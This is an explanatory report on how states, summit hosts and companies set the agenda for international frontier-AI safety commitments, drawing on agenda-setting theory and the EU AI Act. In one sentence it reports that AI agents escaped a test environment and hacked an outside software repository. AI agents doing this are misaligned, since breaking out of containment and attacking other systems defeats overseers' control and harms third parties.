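# Who sets the agenda for international AI safety commitments, and through what channels

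## What is an agenda, and what have states and companies agreed so far?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made public commitments on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to publish what they will do if they find them. Governments have promised to build up their own testing bodies, share findings and support a common scientific report. Most commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. They come from a loose set of forums: a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United Nations, the G7, standards bodies, and talks between the United States and China.

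No global body has the right to propose AI rules that governments must then decide on. The European Commission has such a right, but only for European Union law. Some safety issues still reach national leaders. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also signed it, but at the global level she could only join a request.

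Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Seven weeks later, Britain and France signed a different text, the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which covers independent evaluation, incident reporting and the ability to shut models down. Both texts include incident reporting, but only the call requests a new world institution. Research on agenda-setting tries to explain such differences.

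In this report, an agenda is the list of issues that a forum formally takes up. It does not include what the forum decides about them. Agenda-setting means getting an issue onto that list, keeping it off, or setting the terms in which people discuss it.

### Three accounts of how issues get taken up

The theory comes from the study of American domestic politics. In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) complained that their colleagues studied who influenced key decisions but paid little attention to who had chosen the alternatives. They quoted the political scientist Robert Dahl, who guessed that the magazine publisher Henry Luce had a thousand or ten thousand times more control than he did over the alternatives scheduled for debate at a national election. They also drew on the sociologist William Gamson's idea of "stable unrepresentation", which holds that groups outside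 the political arena tend to stay outside because its normal working favours those already in it. Finally, they wanted to know how a dormant issue, such as pollution, becomes a live controversy when the grievance behind it has existed for years.

Cobb and Elder distinguished the public agenda from the formal agenda. The public agenda, which they called systemic, consists of the issues that members of a political community commonly think deserve public attention and fall within the legitimate authority of government. *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes this definition. The formal agenda is much shorter and contains only the issues that a particular decision-making body has taken up for serious consideration. People publicly debated the risks of frontier AI through much of 2023, and those risks entered a formal agenda on 4 September of that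 year, when the British government published five objectives for the Bletchley summit.

The definition fits international politics imperfectly because it assumes an authority with a known jurisdiction. No global authority of this kind exists for AI, so people who want an issue taken up must often argue first about which forum should handle it.

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why an idea's time comes when it does. He described three largely separate streams. The first is problems, which are conditions that people have come to think somebody should act on, often after an accident or a crisis. The second is proposals, which specialists may have worked on for years before any politician shows interest. The third is politics, meaning elections, changes of government, public mood and pressure from organised groups.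 An issue rises on the agenda when the streams join, which usually happens only briefly. Kingdon called people who invest time and reputation in linking a problem to a proposal "policy entrepreneurs". They need to have the proposal ready when the streams join.

September 2026 looks like such a moment. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI software repository Hugging Face. Proposals for independent testing had circulated since at least 2023. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly within days of several technology executives calling for slower AI development. The model is easier to apply in hindsight, though, because analysts tend to identify a window by seeing that a proposal got through it.

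*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes how issues can be kept off the agenda through "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, and political institutions and procedures. The pace of AI development may be an example. Executives had just publicly asked for a slowdown, but The Straits Times observed that the September call does not suggest one outright.

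The published text of a declaration cannot show whether anyone kept an issue out. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate nondecisions that somebody brings about by covert control from those that follow from the general bias of a political system. The objection applies to AI diplomacy too. An issue may be missing from a declaration because a government vetoed it, because the organisers guessed that it would not pass, or because nobody raised it. It is safer to call an omission a nondecision only where there is evidence that someone raised the issue and someone else stopped it. That rule will miss some real cases, since the most effective exclusion discourages people from raising an issue at all.

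### Raising, admitting, drafting, adopting

When people say that a government, scientist or company "set the agenda", they may be referring to success at any of four steps. Someone raises an issue, someone with authority over the forum puts it on the agenda, officials draft a text about it, and governments or companies adopt the text. Different people usually control each step, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

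The Bletchley summit shows the gaps between them. Many groups could raise issues, including at events that the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK hosted beforehand. The British government decided which issues to admit to the agenda, and fixed the summit's five objectives two months ahead. The countries attending adopted the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also lists bolder ideas that participants raised. Some suggested that models should count as dangerous until proven safe, with "gates" to pass before deployment. Others wanted governments to test models early in their training, or to limit how often a machine may fail or surprise its users. Several expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Participants agreed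 to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France. The summit had therefore discussed making a safety test a condition of deployment, but no state had committed itself to one.

Drafting and adoption can also overlap, as they did with the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published the next day, lists nine states and nine companies. It includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which are not on the Canadian list, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI and the civil society organisations.

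The wording also differs. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the Dutch text adds verification. This is a significant addition because verification means checking whether others keep their promises, and the September call had been for an institution able to do that. Neither government explains the difference, so crediting a particular state with the word would require seeing the drafts.

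### The forums and their rules

The forums differ most in who decides what goes on the agenda. In the summit series, the government hosting each summit decides. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the University of Oxford with contributors from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, found that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. It recommended that three successive hosts plan the agenda together. Other forums have older rules, which usually make the decision more collective.

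| Forum | Members | Who fixes the agenda | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026, Geneva due in June 2027) | Those the host invites: 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, a far larger group in Paris | The host government | Declarations, voluntary company commitments |
| United Nations | 193 states; 15 of them on the Security Council | Member states | Resolutions, expert reports, dialogues |
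| G7 | Seven large industrial democracies, with the EU taking part | The country holding the yearly presidency | Leaders' statements, voluntary codes |
| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | Member governments, in its council and committees | Recommendations, guidance, data |
| Network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) | In early 2025, institutes from nine countries and the European AI Office | The member institutes | Joint tests, shared methods |
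| Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC | National standards organisations | Members, who vote on proposals for new work | Technical standards, voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| US-China talks | Two governments | The two leaders and their senior officials | Separate statements, a planned incident channel |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Member governments | Treaties that bind the states ratifying them |

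An actor with little say in one forum can try another. Finland and Norway used the week of the UN General Assembly, when most leaders were already in New York. Britain, which no longer hosts the summits, intends to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The US-China talks follow the leaders' travel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* counted meetings in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026, with another expected in Miami in December.

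### The main commitments, 2023 to November 2026

- 30 October 2023: the G7 publishes principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the result of its Hiroshima Process.
- 1–2 November 2023: at Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU adopt a declaration on frontier AI and back a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments and companies agrees on testing the next generation of models before release.
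- 21–22 May 2024: sixteen developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promises to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025.
- 5 September 2024: the Council of Europe opens for signature its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the other items here, it binds the states that ratify it.
- 22 September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which provides for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.
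- July 2026: China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports the signing of an agreement on a new global AI organisation.
- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- Late September 2026: the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agree to create a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.
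- 9 November 2026: nine states and nine companies, in the Dutch edition, sign the Paris Declaration.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen and, on the American account, agree that humans must be involved in military decisions that use it.

Some of these entries are much firmer than others. The Seoul commitments came with a deadline, so outsiders could check them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker that found six of the sixteen companies fully compliant after the deadline, four partly compliant and six short of what they had promised. The Paris Declaration will be harder to check because, as Libnanews noted, the French presidency's communiqué set out no timetable or sanctions.

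The US-China items are the least settled. In mid-November the two countries' channel for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet working, and they communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two sides described the Shenzhen understanding separately. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more broadly that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, without mentioning military operations. Trump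 also announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The American government signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the latter. In the same weeks, it used its power to convene others on AI issues of its own choosing. On 15 November it announced a declaration with nine partners, including Britain and Japan, on protecting AI supply chains against theft, smuggling and economic coercion. VOA's account of that declaration covers the security of technology and infrastructure, but not how models behave.

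### Four tests for a claim of influence

Governments, campaigners and companies all have reasons to say that a commitment was their doing. Four tests help to sort such claims:

1. They raised the issue before others did.
2. Their wording, or something close to it, reappears in the adopted text.
3. They had access to the people who drafted it.
4. The item would probably have been absent without them.

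The claim that Finland and Norway set the agenda for the Paris Declaration does only moderately well on the first test, because independent evaluation was already under discussion at Bletchley and the G7's 2023 code had asked developers to work towards reporting incidents. The institution with power to convene states was a more distinctive part of the September call.

The second test gives a mixed result. The declaration cites the call by name, and both texts include requests for independent evaluation and for sharing information about serious incidents. But the declaration omits the capability thresholds, and the closest it comes to creating an institution is a promise to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". If Finland and Norway influenced the declaration, they had the least influence on the ideas that were most distinctively theirs.

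As for access, both governments signed the declaration, and Stubb publicly welcomed the business leaders' part in the discussion. But the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had called the meeting, and the declaration does not name its drafters. The signatures show that both governments saw the final text, but not whether anyone consulted them while the wording could still change.

The fourth test is the hardest to meet because it depends on something that did not happen. November 2026 has no comparison case, and several causes favoured the same outcome: the summer's incidents, the executives' warnings, and a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had also endorsed the idea of a new institution on the day of the call. Incident reporting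 might well have reached Paris even without Finland and Norway.

Getting what one asked for does not prove that one has power, even when there are no rival causes. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but he may be a trained soldier who would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too. They also discuss the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that a majority will like, Congress may pass every one of them even though the president has no power over it. Likewise, a government that asks companies only for promises they are ready to make will collect many signatures, and a researcher who offers officials only proposals they already favour will see many of them accepted.

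Comparing cases can reduce the doubt a little. If an issue drops off the agenda under a new host while the technical problem stays the same, the earlier host probably mattered. If a proposal fails in a forum where its sponsor lacks access but succeeds in one where the sponsor has it, access probably mattered. Dated drafts would be better evidence than either comparison, as would testimony from officials who opposed the item and can say who changed their minds.

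## What changes when no supranational executive can propose the rules?

The European Union offers a comparison for AI diplomacy because one of its institutions does hold proposal power, the right to put forward the text on which others must decide. Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU can normally pass legislation only on a proposal from the European Commission, a supranational executive whose members may not take instructions from any government. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, must usually both agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

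### The Commission's right of initiative

The Commission's right to propose laws would matter little if others could freely rewrite its proposals. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (*Institutional and Financial Provisions*), the Council can generally amend a Commission proposal only by unanimity. It can usually adopt the same proposal unamended by a qualified majority, which means at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A single government that sides with the Commission can therefore block a change that all the others want. The main exceptions are the budget and conciliation, a late stage in which Parliament and Council delegations negotiate a joint text. Article 294 (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2020) lets the Council's side approve that text by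 qualified majority, so the Commission loses this protection if a dispute reaches conciliation.

The Commission can also amend or withdraw its proposal until the Council has acted. In its *Twenty-Second Report* (2008), the British House of Lords' Select Committee on European Union noted that the Commission had said it might withdraw a proposal if ministers diluted it too much, but the committee could not establish whether it had ever done so. In May 2013 the Commission withdrew a proposal on financial assistance to countries outside the EU. It had wanted to decide on each grant of assistance itself, but Parliament and the Council had agreed that each should need its own law. The Council sued, arguing that the treaties gave the Commission no power to withdraw a proposal (European Parliament, Members' Research Service, 2015). The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in April 2015.

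The European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to propose a law but cannot require it to. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), Parliament can make a request by a majority of all its members (Article 225), and the Council can do so by a simple majority (Article 241). If the Commission declines, it only has to give its reasons. Parliament has long resented this, and in 2022 it voted by 420 to 117 for a right to propose laws itself, according to the European Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*. It also complained that most of its formal requests between 2011 and 2019 had not led to an appropriate proposal.

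Although only the Commission can propose, many of its ideas come from elsewhere. The Lords committee reprinted the Commission's own count of its 1998 proposals. Only 18, or 5 per cent, were new initiatives by the Commission. Another 35 per cent adapted existing law to scientific, economic or social developments, 31 per cent carried out international obligations, and 17 per cent answered express requests from other EU bodies, member states or businesses. The committee treated these figures cautiously, because the categories overlap and the Commission may have wanted to play down its own role. It concluded that the Commission had more power than the count suggests, since no law can pass unless the Commission proposes it. Parliament once had a clause added to a regulation on access to documents, requiring the Commission to review the regulation after three years. Parliament expected amendments,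 but the Commission declined to propose any, and Catherine Day, then its secretary-general, told the committee that the Commission had "the right to say no".

### What the right to propose is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the advantage of being the only one who can propose. In the model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and must put it to a local referendum. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, spending falls back to a level that the law fixes in advance. A voter who wants a moderate budget may then accept a large one because the fallback is worse.

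Suppose five states are negotiating an AI safety rule whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. The present level is 2, and the states' ideal levels are 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Each state prefers levels closer to its ideal and accepts any proposal at least as close to its ideal as the present level. The state whose ideal is 9 makes the proposal.

The state at 5 is three points away from the present level, so it will accept any increase up to 8, three points above its ideal. By the same reasoning, the state at 3 accepts increases up to 4 and the state at 6 accepts increases up to 10. The state at 1 already finds the rule too strict and accepts no increase.

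Suppose first that a majority decides and nobody can amend the proposal. The state at 9 is the proposer and needs two more votes, which are easiest to win from the states at 6 and 5. The state at 5 would accept 8 but not 9, so the proposer asks for 8 and wins by three votes to two. If it asked for 9, the proposal would fail and the level would stay at 2.

If a majority can also amend the proposal, the result is 5. The states at 1, 3 and 5 would vote to replace 8 with 5. After that no amendment can win, because those three states oppose anything higher and the states at 5, 6 and 9 oppose anything lower. The state at 9 still made the first proposal, but it gains much less from it.

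Under consensus, the level stays at 2 because the state at 1 refuses any increase and the other four refuse any reduction. If the state at 1 is absent, the state at 3 becomes the hardest to satisfy, and the proposer can get 4. If the state at 3 is also absent, only the states at 5, 6 and 9 remain, and the proposer can get 8.

| Procedure | Who sets the limit | Result | States under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
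| Majority vote, no amendments | The state at 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Majority vote, free amendments | The state at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Consensus of all five | The state at 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Consensus without the state at 1 | The state at 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Consensus without the states at 1 and 3 | The state at 5 | 8 | 3 |

Under consensus, choosing the participants can replace the right to propose. The state at 9 gets 8 either from a majority vote on a proposal that nobody can amend or from a consensus among three states. But the rule passed by majority covers all five states, including the two that voted against it, while the consensus rule covers only three. If the two absent states are home to major AI developers, a strict rule that does not cover them may do less for safety than a milder rule that does.

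Drafting still matters once the participants are in the room. Without the state at 1, the other four can all accept any level from 2 to 4. They all prefer 3 to anything lower, so whoever controls the draft can push towards either end of the range from 3 to 4. With only the states at 5, 6 and 9 present, the drafter can push towards either end of a wider range, from 5 to 8.

The EU's procedure is closest to a majority vote without amendments. If the proposal were 8, amending it to 5 would need the consent of the state at 9, which would refuse. But a qualified majority is harder to reach than a simple one, which weakens the proposer. If four of the five states had to agree, the proposer would need the state at 3 and could get no more than 4.

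Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the proposer gains more when the fallback is worse. In a majority vote without amendments, lowering the fallback from its present level of 2 to 0 would let the state whose ideal is 9 get exactly that. Raising it to 4 would cut the result to 6, and at 5 or above no increase could pass. Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon's school districts as a test. Each district's fallback budget depended on its 1916 spending, increased by 6 per cent a year, so fallbacks varied widely for reasons unrelated to current spending. Under the model, voters with lower fallbacks should approve higher budgets, other things being equal. An AI accident may similarly help a proposer by making governments less content with having no agreement.

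### Bargains that the model leaves out

The model covers one vote on one issue. Romer and Rosenthal set aside logrolling, in which parties trade support across issues, and assumed that the proposer knows everyone's preferences, which a diplomat usually has to guess. Real negotiations also allow side payments. The state at 1 might accept a level of 4 in return for access to computing power, and the four others might think the trade worthwhile because the agreement would then cover that state.

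When several issues are open at once, there may be no stable result like the 5 in the example. Suppose three states must choose one main topic for a meeting. The first ranks testing highest, then incident reporting, then funding. The second ranks incident reporting highest, then funding, then testing. The third ranks funding highest, then testing, then incident reporting. Testing then beats incident reporting, incident reporting beats funding, and funding beats testing, each by two votes to one. If the chair puts two topics to a vote and then sets the winner against the remaining topic, the topic held back always wins, provided the states vote for what they prefer.

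Summit declarations also differ from the model because no government has to sign them. The United States and Britain declined to sign at Paris in February 2025, and the other governments issued the declaration without them. In the five-state example, the proposer could invite everyone, offer a text at 8 and collect three signatures. The result would be the same as if it had invited only those three states, but it would not offend the others by leaving them out. A proposer that needs a particular state's signature cannot do this, and must draft a text that state will accept.

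### The power of the chair

In most international negotiations, the chair is the closest equivalent to a proposer. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments guard their authority closely but still hand control of the process to one of their own, because negotiations among many parties tend to go wrong without a chair to do three jobs. The first is managing the agenda, which may otherwise become overcrowded, underdeveloped or unstable, as in the meeting-topic example. The second is brokering agreement, since states may hide what they would really accept and miss a deal that would suit all of them. The third is representing the group to outsiders.

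A chair carries out these tasks with two resources that other negotiators lack, information and control of procedure. A chair who knows each side's limits can see a possible agreement that the sides cannot. Chairs also generally decide how often the parties meet, in what order they take up issues, who may speak, how they vote and how to summarise the results. Tallberg argued that chairs use these resources for both collective and private gain, making an agreement more likely but also steering it towards the version that suits them. In the example without the state at 1, all four states gain if a chair finds the range between 3 and 4, but a chair who wants strict rules will aim for 4.

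Tallberg's evidence comes mainly from the EU, where governments took turns holding the Council presidency. In a separate article, he studied Germany's chairing of one set of negotiations and France's chairing of the 2000 conference on treaty reform, and concluded that the presidency could help governments with opposing positions agree and let the government in office influence who gained. Tallberg (2009) also addressed the objection that the EU is unique. That objection has force for AI summits, because EU governments negotiate all year round under detailed rules, and a chair who abuses the position will soon have to negotiate under another chair. A government that hosts one AI summit may not face the same people again.

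A chair's interest in the outcome is not necessarily a drawback. Tallberg (2002) noted in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* that most scholars of mediation no longer expect mediators to be neutral, and that some find them most effective when they have a stake in the result. The other parties still need a reason to accept the chair's text, however. Blavoukos and Bourantonis examined four cases at the United Nations and divided the conditions on a chair's influence into its mandate, its resources and formal constraints, especially the decision rule. Consensus is a particularly restrictive rule. In the example, even a skilful chair cannot raise the level above 2 with all five states in the room, unless side payments or a second issue is available.

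### Choosing among rival forums

The five states would disagree about where to negotiate as well as about the rule itself. The state at 9 would favour a small group of willing states. The state at 1 would favour a consensus forum that includes everyone, because there it could block any increase. The state at 5 would do best under majority voting with free amendments, which would produce the rule it wants. Arguments about whether the UN, the G7 or a summit should handle AI safety may therefore be partly about how strict the rules should be.

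Governments have more forums to choose from than they once did. *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) describes the growth of bodies such as the G20 and the Financial Stability Board, which resemble traditional international organisations but typically lack a large bureaucracy and a firm basis in international law. The AI summits are an even looser arrangement of this kind. They have no large permanent staff to prepare texts, so whichever government holds the chair does much of that work, and a dissatisfied government can start another process fairly easily.

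Velasco and colleagues faced this trade-off when they considered who should attend future AI summits. Opening a summit to every country would give it more international weight but make agreement harder, while a small group would have to justify leaving others out. They proposed a core group for the governance of advanced AI and a wider track on its public benefits. Their possible members for the core group included China, the United States, the EU and thirteen other countries, which would make agreement somewhat harder than in a narrower group. They also warned against relying heavily on the network of AI safety institutes, because China was not a member and might feel excluded.

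Switching forums has limits, because a government that takes a proposal to a friendlier group does not bring the other governments with it. Velasco and colleagues also warned that parallel efforts could draw political attention away from the summits. The strategy works best when the participants can achieve something by themselves, such as agreeing on how to test their own companies' models, and less well for a limit on development that rivals outside the group could ignore.

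### How general-purpose AI entered the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a hard test of the idea that whoever proposes the rules sets the agenda. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft regulated systems mainly by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk while a spam filter did not. It contained no specific duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The summit commitments centre on these models.

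The Council and Parliament added those duties. In late 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, put general-purpose systems into a compromise text, mainly to make clear that the law would not normally cover them. France took over in January 2022 and drafted duties for them. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 would have applied the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes, with the Commission settling the details later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so ChatGPT's success cannot explain why the Council took up the issue. That success may well have influenced Parliament, which adopted a separate set of duties for what it called foundation models on 14 June 2023.

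The duties nearly failed in the final negotiations, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023 and called for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The December 2023 agreement kept binding duties and gave codes of practice a role in meeting them. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

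Article 293 did not stop any of this, because it protects the Commission only against changes it opposes. The Commission can alter its own proposal, and the Lords committee found that it often does so informally while ministers' officials are still negotiating. Once it accepts a change, the Council no longer needs unanimity. The Commission may have been persuaded that its first draft had a gap, or decided that resisting both legislators would endanger the whole law. Although only the Commission had the right to propose the law, Parliament and the Council added what became one of its best-known parts.

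The Commission still played a substantial role, because its 2021 proposal gave the Council and Parliament a bill they could add the duties to. Without that bill, they could have asked the Commission to propose a law on general-purpose AI, but could not have forced it to.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. It made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, responsible for organising the code. The office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, rather than drafting the code alone. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and risk governance within companies. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned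 at Bletchley, chaired the group on technical measures.

Nearly a thousand participants joined the process, which opened on 30 September 2024. They included model developers, companies that use the models, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. Model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The final text, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

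This procedure separated powers that an AI summit usually leaves with the host. The AI Office convened the process, chose the chairs and set the timetable, while the chairs controlled the drafts. Participants could comment but had no vote on the text. Once the text was final, each company faced something close to Romer and Rosenthal's yes-or-no choice. The Commission's first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

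Parts of the code had precedents outside the EU. Velasco and colleagues listed it among the initiatives that had built on the summit commitments, and several of its leading signatories had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A promise made in a forum where nobody had the right to propose law was thus used in a code backed by law. The overlap also makes it harder to tell whether companies signed because of the legal pressure or because the code asked for some things they had already agreed to do.

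A company that stayed out of the Seoul summit commitments had no obligations under them, but Meta, which refused to sign the code, was still subject to the AI Act and had to show by other means that it complied. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if the code was not ready in time or proved inadequate. Companies would therefore be regulated even without the code, which gave them a reason to help draft it.

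### How much a formal right of proposal explains

The right of proposal explains when the EU began to legislate on AI and why it had a single text to work on. It does not explain the duties for general-purpose models, which came from the legislators, or the detailed wording of the code, which appointed chairs wrote using comments from a thousand participants. It also does not explain why refusing to sign the code has so little effect on a company's legal duties. The effect is small because the EU can pass a law by qualified majority and enforce it against companies that dislike it.

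In every version of the five-state example, the state at 9 makes the proposal, but the result ranges from 2 to 8 depending on who may amend it, how many states must agree and who is present. A world body with the right to propose AI rules would be limited in the same way. If all states still had to consent, it could raise an issue that they would rather avoid and make them refuse in public, but it could not pass a rule that the state at 1 rejected. In existing forums, who is invited, who chairs and what states lose by staying out are therefore better guides to influence than who formally writes the proposal.

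## What does the host of an AI summit decide?

The government that hosts an AI summit chooses its title, topics and guests, organises the preparations, drafts the main text and has a large say in who hosts the next one. None of this requires a vote. The series has no founding treaty, so Britain, South Korea, France and India could each largely start over. Guests who dislike the result can stay away, send a junior minister or refuse to sign.

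### Title and scope

The UK government called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and published five objectives focused on safety. Participants were to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, set up a process for international collaboration on its safety, discuss what individual organisations should do, identify areas for joint safety research, and show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

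Britain also gave delegates its own account of the risks and its own list of good safety practices to work from. On 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, it published a discussion paper on what frontier AI could do and how it might cause harm. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on the subject the next day. On 27 October the government published a guide to safety practices, and seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published their own safety policies.

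Guests could still raise other matters. In its summary of the summit, the UK government noted worries about election interference, discrimination and inequality. Military AI also came up, although it was not the main subject on either day. But Britain had built the sessions around the five objectives, none of which was devoted to these topics.

Later hosts dropped "safety" from the summit's title. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety. France held an AI Action Summit with five themes, and India held an AI Impact Summit with seven, which it called chakras. The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the seven.

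| Summit | Published topics | Share given to frontier AI safety | Text adopted | Who took part and who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI; international process; measures by organisations; safety research; AI for good | Four of five objectives | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the host, and the EU; all signed |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety; innovation; inclusivity | One of three goals | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration; 27 countries and the EU signed the statement |
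| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Public-interest AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global governance | Part of one of five themes | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 100 countries took part; about 60 signed, without the US and UK |
| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | Access to AI resources; growth and social good; secure and trusted AI; science; social empowerment; human capital; resilient and efficient systems | Part of one of seven themes | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it |

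Counting headings is a crude measure because it doesn't capture how long officials spent on each topic or what they wrote under it. But the wording suggests the same conclusion. The Paris statement praised the earlier summits' work on AI safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but contained no new commitment on frontier models. At New Delhi, the nearest theme was secure and trusted AI, which could cover hospital software as well as frontier models.

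The change of host is a likely cause of safety losing its place on the summit agenda between May 2024 and February 2025. AI models became more capable over that period, so the technical problem had not shrunk. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 is a less likely cause, because France had chosen its themes the year before.

The Swiss communications office, BAKOM (2026), describes the Paris summit as a turn towards AI's opportunities and a showcase for France as a centre of innovation. It also credits the summit with raising the series to a new level. BAKOM belongs to the ministry preparing the next summit, in Geneva, so its favourable view of Paris is a clue to Swiss intentions.

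### Invitations

Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to Bletchley. The guests included the United States and China as well as Chile, Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines (Velasco et al.). On the second day Britain met a smaller group of governments, along with leading developers and some civil society representatives. China had signed the declaration but was not part of the testing plan the smaller group agreed on.

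The two days resemble two versions of the five-state example. Britain got a general text from a wide range of governments, then shortened the guest list and got something more specific, but only from the participants who stayed.

South Korea and Britain, which organised the Seoul summit together, kept this arrangement, with a virtual meeting for the smaller group of leaders and a larger meeting for ministers. Velasco and colleagues describe the participants as the same 28, but the signatories differed slightly. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, signed the Seoul ministers' statement, and China did not.

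On 30 October 2023, more than a hundred organisations and individuals protested against Britain's guest list and choice of topic in a public letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and a closed event, in which a few large companies had too much influence and the workers and communities already affected by AI had too little. They also argued that speculation about distant catastrophes was drawing attention away from harms such as discrimination by automated systems.

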